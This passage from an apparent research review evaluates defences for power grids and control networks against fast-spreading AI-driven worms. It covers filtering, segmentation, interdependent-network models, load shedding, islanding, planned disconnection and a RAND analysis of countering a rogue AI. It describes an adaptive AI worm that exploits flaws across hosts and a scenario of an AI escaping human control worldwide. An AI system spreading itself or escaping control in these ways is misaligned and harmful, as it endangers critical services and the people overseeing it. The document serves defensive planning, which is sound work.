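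Filters at a few large internet providers worked better than filters at thousands of customer networks, because large providers also carry other networks' traffic. The ten best-connected networks lay on nearly 90% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. But even with filters at the top 100, a worm making 100 infection attempts per second still infected at least 18% of hosts, however quickly the filters reacted. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of paths without a filter. In their table, however, that figure is for paths between networks, and 1.1% of paths between individual hosts had no filter, which matters more for a worm.

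In the simulation, the systems detected every infected host and never blocked a healthy one, which is optimistic. Nobody repaired a host during the 24 hours, a pessimistic assumption that was reasonable for Code Red but would not be for a worm that takes weeks to spread.

Slower AI worms would relax both requirements. For the worm in the earlier example, which doubles every three days, defenders would have about four days to block addresses instead of 20 minutes. Partial coverage would also help more. If repairs took ten days, which gave that worm an R0 of 2.3, blocking about 57% of paths at random would bring R0 below 1.

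It is less certain that defenders would use the extra time. In *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, Paganini (2026) reports that one organisation's security team isolated hosts within minutes, while another's did not know about the breach until CISA told it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* adds that the stronger team stopped the first intrusion, after which the testers continued from an assumed foothold. The testers gained full control of the central account system at both organisations. Averaging the two teams' reaction times would hide the risk that a worm could persist for months at the second organisation.

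### Mixing software

A worm that depends on one flaw can infect only hosts with that flaw. If neighbouring hosts run different software, the worm may be unable to spread to them. Where any host can contact any other, it doesn't matter which hosts run which software, and diversity helps only by reducing the share of hosts that are vulnerable.

In a hypothetical network, equal numbers of hosts run each of four kinds of software, and a worm that could enter every host would have an R0 of 3. The table uses the SIR model and assumes that the outbreak does not die out by chance.

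| Kinds of software the worm can enter | R0 after counting only vulnerable hosts | Share of all hosts infected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 | Almost none |
| Two | 1.5 | 29% |
| Three | 2.25 | 64% |
| Four | 3 | 94% |

Software diversity prevents an outbreak of a worm that can exploit only one flaw, but it does not change how far a worm spreads if it can enter every kind of software. The network's owner still pays to maintain four systems and has more flaws to repair in total.

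Guan and colleagues measured their AI worm's 62% reach on a network that mixed Linux, Windows and small connected devices. This is good evidence that different operating systems alone don't stop such a worm. The test doesn't establish whether diversity limits the worm's spread, because they planted a flaw on every host and did not repeat the test on a uniform network. Diversity does limit failures not caused by worms, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update, which affected only Windows computers.

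### Which measures still work against an agent that adapts

Patching, software diversity and content filtering all rely on a worm attacking every host in the same way, which an AI worm need not do. Moore and colleagues noted in 2003 that if a worm's data differed on every host, each infection could need its own filter, and content filtering would do no better than address blocking. The time available to respond to a worm as fast as Code Red would then fall from two hours to 20 minutes.

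Patching still has some value because each repaired flaw lowers the agent's chance of success on that host, and R0 falls in proportion. An analyst can model a patch as a small cut in the success rate instead of removing the host from the vulnerable population.

Limits on what a host can reach apply whichever flaw an agent exploits. An agent on an infected office computer cannot attack a controller it has no path to, however many methods it knows. Guan and colleagues list network isolation as one way to slow an AI worm. For high-risk control systems, NCSC suggests considering a data diode, a device built so that data can physically pass in only one direction. Unlike a firewall, it cannot be misconfigured to allow traffic the other way. The drawback is that nobody can send commands or updates back through it.

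Segmentation could also cut a worm off from the computing power it needs. In Guan and colleagues' design, a copy in a segment without a GPU could not choose its next step if segmentation blocked its access to the hosts that run the language model. This advantage would shrink if models could run on cheap devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect.

No test described here measures how much segmentation slows an AI worm, because every host in Guan and colleagues' network could reach every other. Repeating their experiment with the same hosts split into several segments would measure this. Until then, the case for segmentation against adaptive agents rests on the reasoning that an agent can spread only to hosts it can reach, and on how well segment boundaries hold when human testers try to cross them.

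## Network changes that stop failures crossing between systems

Segmentation and patching limit how many computers a worm reaches, but some outbreaks will get past them. Operators can also prepare their systems so that losing some computers doesn't stop a service, or so that a service that stops doesn't take others down. Most of these preparations weaken dependency links. But a link that lets failures through often also carries control signals, spare power or other help.

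### Where to break the chain

An operator can make a node independent of the other network. Backup power keeps a communication site running without the grid for as long as the battery or fuel lasts. Local control lets substation equipment run without instructions from the control centre. Manual operation replaces lost computers with people. Islanding splits a power grid into sections that can each run alone, and planned disconnection cuts a control system off from other networks before a worm can reach it.

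Whether batteries or local control work better depends on where the failure starts. In the invented three-substation grid, where the worm stopped server 1, a battery at server 2 would have saved only substation A, while local control at substation B would have saved all three. Batteries matter more after a storm, when the first failures are in the grid and operators need the control network to respond.

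Both measures leave the control link in place while it works. Korkali and colleagues recommend backup power for this reason, and also suggest it for traffic signals on important roads. Removing the link would leave the control centre unable to stop an overload.

### Choosing which nodes to make independent

In *Towards designing robust coupled networks* (2011), Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues looked for the smallest number of independent nodes that would turn an abrupt collapse into a gradual one. They used the percolation model on two Erdős–Rényi networks with an average degree of 4 and random failures in one of them. An independent node needs no partner in the other network, but it still fails if it loses its connection to its own network's giant component.

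| Independent nodes | Initial failures that destroy the giant component | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | Abrupt |
| 10%, chosen at random | About 45% | Abrupt |
| 10%, the best connected in each network | About 65% | Gradual |
| All | 75% | Gradual |

With random selection, about 40% of the nodes had to be independent before the collapse became gradual, four times as many as when the best-connected nodes were chosen. Averaged over all levels of damage, the gain from choosing well rather than randomly looks smaller, at most 12% to 15% for these networks and almost 30% for heavy-tailed ones.

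It also matters which network's hubs an operator picks. Schneider and colleagues tested making the two partners in selected pairs of nodes independent of each other. Picking pairs by their number of links in the network where the failures began worked barely better than picking them at random, because the initial failures can hit an independent hub as easily as any other node. Picking them by their links in the other network worked much better, because a well-connected node there cuts off many others when it fails. For a worm that starts among control computers, this suggests giving local control to the best-connected substations first.

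Choosing nodes by betweenness, the number of shortest routes that pass through a node, sometimes works better than choosing them by number of links. Schneider and colleagues found this when they modelled networks made of four clusters with a single link between each pair, because betweenness picks out the nodes that bridge clusters.

Schneider and colleagues then applied the method to a map of Italy with 310 power nodes and 39 communication servers, each dependent on the nearest power station. Making four of the servers independent of the power stations significantly improved resilience when 14 random servers failed. The researchers present this as protection against a repeat of the 2003 blackout, but the official inquiry attributed that blackout to overloaded lines, which their model leaves out.

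### Nodes that support their neighbours

An independent node stops working in this model once it is cut off from the giant component. In *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016) studied nodes that can keep a small cut-off cluster running, as a local generator or a satellite link might. Nodes in such a cluster still need their partners in the other network.

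For two fully dependent Erdős–Rényi networks, reinforcing a random 17.6% of the nodes in each (exactly 1 − √e/2) is enough to prevent an abrupt collapse at any average degree. The requirement falls quickly as dependence weakens. At an average degree of 4, the paper's formula gives 12% when 90% of nodes depend on the other network and 5% when 75% do. The requirement rises to 35% for three fully dependent networks. The paper's own results reach 28% for some networks in which most nodes have only two links, although it calls 17.6% a universal upper bound.

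Even when an abrupt collapse is prevented, little may keep working. The next table shows results from the model's equations for two fully dependent networks with an average degree of 4, after random damage to both.

| Nodes that survive the initial damage in each network | Working at the end, no reinforced nodes | Working at the end, 17.6% reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 51% |
| 75% | 0% | 37% |
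| 70% | 0% | 7% |
| 60% | 0% | 2% |

Reinforcement keeps 37% of the system working at a level of damage that would otherwise destroy it, but if another 5% of the nodes fail, that share drops to 7%. This decline is mathematically gradual, but customers would hardly be able to tell it from an abrupt collapse. A planner should therefore set a target for the share of service that survives, as well as for whether the collapse is gradual or abrupt.

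Yuan and colleagues also coupled a map of the US power grid to an artificial heavy-tailed network, with 65% of nodes depending on a node in the other network. Reinforcing about 2% of nodes was enough to prevent an abrupt collapse. They caution that the test covers lost connections but not overloads, so the 2% is not a design target.

### Links that carry load between grids

Power lines between neighbouring grids let one grid help the other, but also let overloads spread. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a "sandpile" model to look for the best number of such links. The model adds load to random nodes one unit at a time. When a node's load reaches its number of links, the node passes one unit along each link, which may push its neighbours to their own limits.

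One study simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own network and some probability of having one link to the other. Raising that probability from 0.1% to about 7.5%, or roughly 150 links between the networks, made a cascade through more than half of one network about 70% less likely. Beyond that point, the chance rose again. The first links help because the neighbouring network usually absorbs the load it receives. With too many links, load returns from the neighbour more easily. Each new link also adds capacity, so the system holds more load that can feed a cascade.

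The best level for one network is not necessarily best for both. As Brummitt and colleagues added links, the largest cascades across the two networks combined grew. This growth nearly disappeared when they moved existing links instead, so it came mainly from the extra load. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first did best at a p of about 5% and the second at about 30%. Two grid owners could therefore disagree about a new line even if both wanted only to avoid large blackouts.

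Brummitt and colleagues also used data from two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. Doubling the links to 16 made the largest cascades in one of the grids smaller. But the sandpile model leaves out the laws that govern electricity flow, so it can explain why a best level of coupling might exist but can't locate that level on a real grid. The result doesn't contradict Korkali and colleagues, who found that the best level of coupling was always none or the maximum, because the links in their model carried control signals rather than load.

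The pattern of links can matter as well as the number. *Inhibiting failure spreading in complex networks* (2020) describes a network isolator, which lets power pass between two areas but keeps a line failure in one from changing the flows in the other. In the simplest version, every border node on one side has an identical line to every border node on the other. A line failure in the first area then shifts all the phase angles in the second by the same amount. The flow on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends, so flows within the second area stay the same. In a model of the Scandinavian grid, the isolator blocked the spread completely under the DC approximation and reduced it significantly under the full AC equations. It would not give the same protection against the loss of a power station, which changes how much power has to cross the border.

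La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (*Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, 2018) propose adding links during a cascade to reconnect isolated parts to the giant component, which could limit the damage or prevent complete collapse.

### Shedding load without losing control

Load shedding can spread a failure if it cuts power to communication sites. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) designed a policy that keeps these sites powered. They tested it on random power and communication networks with 500 nodes each and an average of four links per node. A line failed if its flow rose more than 20% above normal, and a power node failed if it lost communication. They measured yield, the share of demand that the grid still served.

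A simple policy that only removed overloads failed when more than 10% of the network was lost. It cut power to communication nodes that controlled generators, so the generators failed too. The new policy has two phases.

1. Find the nodes that no policy could save, because they have lost their path to a generator or control centre, or their support from the other network. Remove them, and repeat until there are none left.
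2. Calculate the smallest cut in demand that keeps every line within its limit and every remaining communication node powered.

With this policy, the yield stayed close to the best possible in the model, which is that of a grid that does not depend on communication. Sparing the communication nodes took little power from other users, because together these nodes accounted for one ten-thousandth of all demand, or 40 kW in a city that uses 400 MW. The yield fell when communication needed a larger share of the power. Connecting each communication node to several power sources raised the yield more than giving each power node several control links did. The averages in these comparisons leave out random networks that failed completely in the first phase, so they somewhat overstate the policy's benefit.

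The policy also assumes that the control centre acts immediately and that sudden changes in load do not trigger protection equipment. Parandehgheibi and colleagues point out that in 2003, swings caused by deliberate load shedding disconnected many generators. The policy is little help if a worm has stopped the control centre, because nobody could then carry out the second phase. Operators could still apply the main idea in advance by putting communication sites on circuits that automatic load shedding does not disconnect.

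### Local control and islanding

A substation that loses its control link needs a rule for what to do next. *Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid* (Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano, 2015) considers two such rules, keeping everything at its last setting or switching everything off. Generators also respond to changes in frequency automatically. At the standard setting, a 0.3-hertz drop on a 60-hertz grid makes a generator with spare capacity raise its output by 10%.

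If these local responses can balance supply and demand in the area that has lost its control link, the area can stay connected to the rest of the grid. Otherwise, the control centre islands the area by opening the lines along its border from the end it still controls. The harm from losing the link therefore depends on the size and position of the failures and on the rule the substation follows, which an operator can choose in advance.

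Islanding works only if each section has roughly enough generation for its own customers. Suppose three towns lie along one power line.

| Town | Generation (MW) | Demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| West | 500 | 300 |
| Middle | 100 | 300 |
| East | 200 | 200 |

If operators split the line between West and Middle, Middle and East have 300 MW of generation for 500 MW of demand. They must shed 200 MW, a quarter of the region's total demand. If operators split the line between Middle and East, supply matches demand in both sections and nobody loses power. The best border can change during the day, for example if East relies on solar panels. An unplanned island may also have too little time to adjust. The Czech area that became isolated in July 2025 lost power immediately despite automatic load shedding.

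### Planning to run in isolation

Governments have begun asking operators to prepare to disconnect their control systems deliberately in a crisis. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* guidance (2025), operators should be able to isolate vital systems from all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running, and to rebuild those systems quickly and completely.

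CISA launched an American initiative with the same name in May 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the initiative is not binding. CISA asks operators to assume that telecommunications, internet access and suppliers may be unreliable, and that intruders may already be inside their control networks. In July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed advice written with the Australian agency, the FBI and other partners.

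That advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), has an operator start by identifying the systems and networks its service cannot run without. The operator then identifies the customers who most need the service, such as other infrastructure operators, and sets a target for how much they must receive, in megawatts or gallons of water per day. Next, it maps every connection to the vital systems, builds points where it can cut those connections, and writes a plan to disconnect in stages. The advice uses a fictional electricity transmission company as its example.

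1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from computers on the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to control systems elsewhere, including those of other grid operators.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The agencies advise operators to decide in advance what will trigger each stage, and to test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss its dependence on another. Control systems often rely on office networks for logins, backups or the correct time, and may malfunction without them. The agencies also warn against letting less critical networks control backup generators and batteries, since an outbreak in those networks could then disable backup power too.

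Isolation has its own risks. Staff must do normally automated work by hand, outside specialists can see less of what is happening, and people move files on removable drives, which may be infected. Isolated systems can also miss security updates, which would leave them more exposed when they reconnect. Guan and colleagues' worm was able to use published information about new flaws, so missing three months of updates could make a system much more vulnerable to a similar worm.

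An operator with many distant sites that communicate through a telecoms company may not be able to isolate its systems completely. The agencies recommend encrypting the traffic between sites, which protects the data but does not keep the link running if the telecoms company fails. They therefore also advise a separate plan for an outage.

The guidance is expert advice and reports no trial of a three-month isolation. The English hospitals hit by WannaCry relied on manual work for only about a week.

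### When disconnection is worth the cost

Disconnecting a control system costs money each time, even if the alarm is false. Suppose an operator provides a service worth $10 million a day and receives 20 alarms in ten years, one of which is real. If the operator does nothing, the real worm stops the service for ten days, a loss of $100 million. If it disconnects for five days after every alarm, it has an 80% chance of preventing the outage. In the other 20% of cases, the worm is already inside.

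| Output lost while disconnected | Cost of 20 disconnections | Expected loss from the worm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disconnects | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| 6% | $60 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $20 million | $220 million |
| 100% | $1 billion | $20 million | $1.02 billion |

The three percentages roughly match the losses at the English hospitals, Maersk and Colonial. Disconnecting after every alarm saves money only with the best manual fallback, and only because false alarms are fairly rare. With 40 alarms instead of 20, the total in the 6% row would be $140 million, more than the cost of doing nothing.

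More generally, disconnection is worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds

cost of disconnecting / (loss from an attack × chance that disconnecting prevents it)

The threshold for disconnecting is 3.75% if disconnecting reduces output by 6%, 12.5% if it reduces output by 20%, and 62.5% if it stops output completely. Better manual operation therefore lowers the threshold as well as the lost output. Weaker evidence would also justify disconnecting if an attack could destroy equipment, because the loss would be much larger.

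Disconnecting in stages can cost less than either extreme. Suppose that an operator turns off remote access after every alarm, at $100,000 each time, and fully isolates its systems only after the five most serious alarms, including the real one. With a 6% loss of output, the total is $37 million: $2 million for turning off remote access, $15 million for full isolation and $20 million in expected losses from the worm. This assumes that waiting for stronger evidence does not give the worm time to get in.

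The calculation covers one operator's losses. If the same alarm leads many operators to disconnect at once, they may cut links that their neighbours need. The joint guidance therefore advises operators to work through these dependencies together beforehand.

### Shutdowns on a global scale

Vermeer (2025) considers much more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. Vermeer assumes that an AI system outside human control has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe far beyond anything the worms tested so far could cause.

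Vermeer assessed three options for responding to a rogue AI. High-altitude nuclear explosions could damage electronics, but their effect on shielded equipment is highly uncertain. They would also harm the power and communication networks people need to respond, and could provoke nuclear retaliation. A global internet shutdown would be hard to complete because the internet has many owners and alternative routes. It would disrupt industrial control, finance and public safety, and would at best contain the AI, which people would then have to remove without the internet. Specialised AI tools to counter the rogue AI would do less collateral damage, but they are speculative and could also escape control.

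Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and coordinate their plans before a crisis. The paper is a preliminary analysis by one researcher, with no experiments. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as segmentation or cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer considers likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. Its conclusion therefore doesn't count against isolation plans for individual operators. Those plans could also reduce the harm from a wider shutdown, because a utility that can run alone for three months would be disrupted less when the internet goes down.

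### What each measure acts on

| Measure | Link in the chain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local control at substations | Lost computers stop the grid | Fairly strong: common industry practice, supported by power-flow models |
| Backup power for communication sites | Lost electricity stops communication | Strong for short outages: mobile networks in the 2025 Iberian blackout |
| Manual operation | Lost computers stop a service | Strong, but varies by sector: worked in hospitals, barely at Colonial |
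| Well-chosen independent or reinforced nodes | Failures pass back and forth between networks | Weak: connectivity models without power flow |
| A limited number of lines between grids | Overloads spread from grid to grid | Weak: sandpile model without power flow |
| Network isolators | A line failure changes flows elsewhere | Moderate: power-flow calculations, including a model of a real grid |
| Load shedding that spares communication sites | Lost electricity stops communication | Moderate: simulations with ideal control |
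| Islanding | A fault spreads through one grid | Moderate: sound physics, but depends on local balance and timing |
| Planned disconnection | A worm reaches the control system | Limited: official advice, no published three-month trial |
| Global internet shutdown | Software spreads worldwide | Very weak: one preliminary analysis, which doubts it would work |
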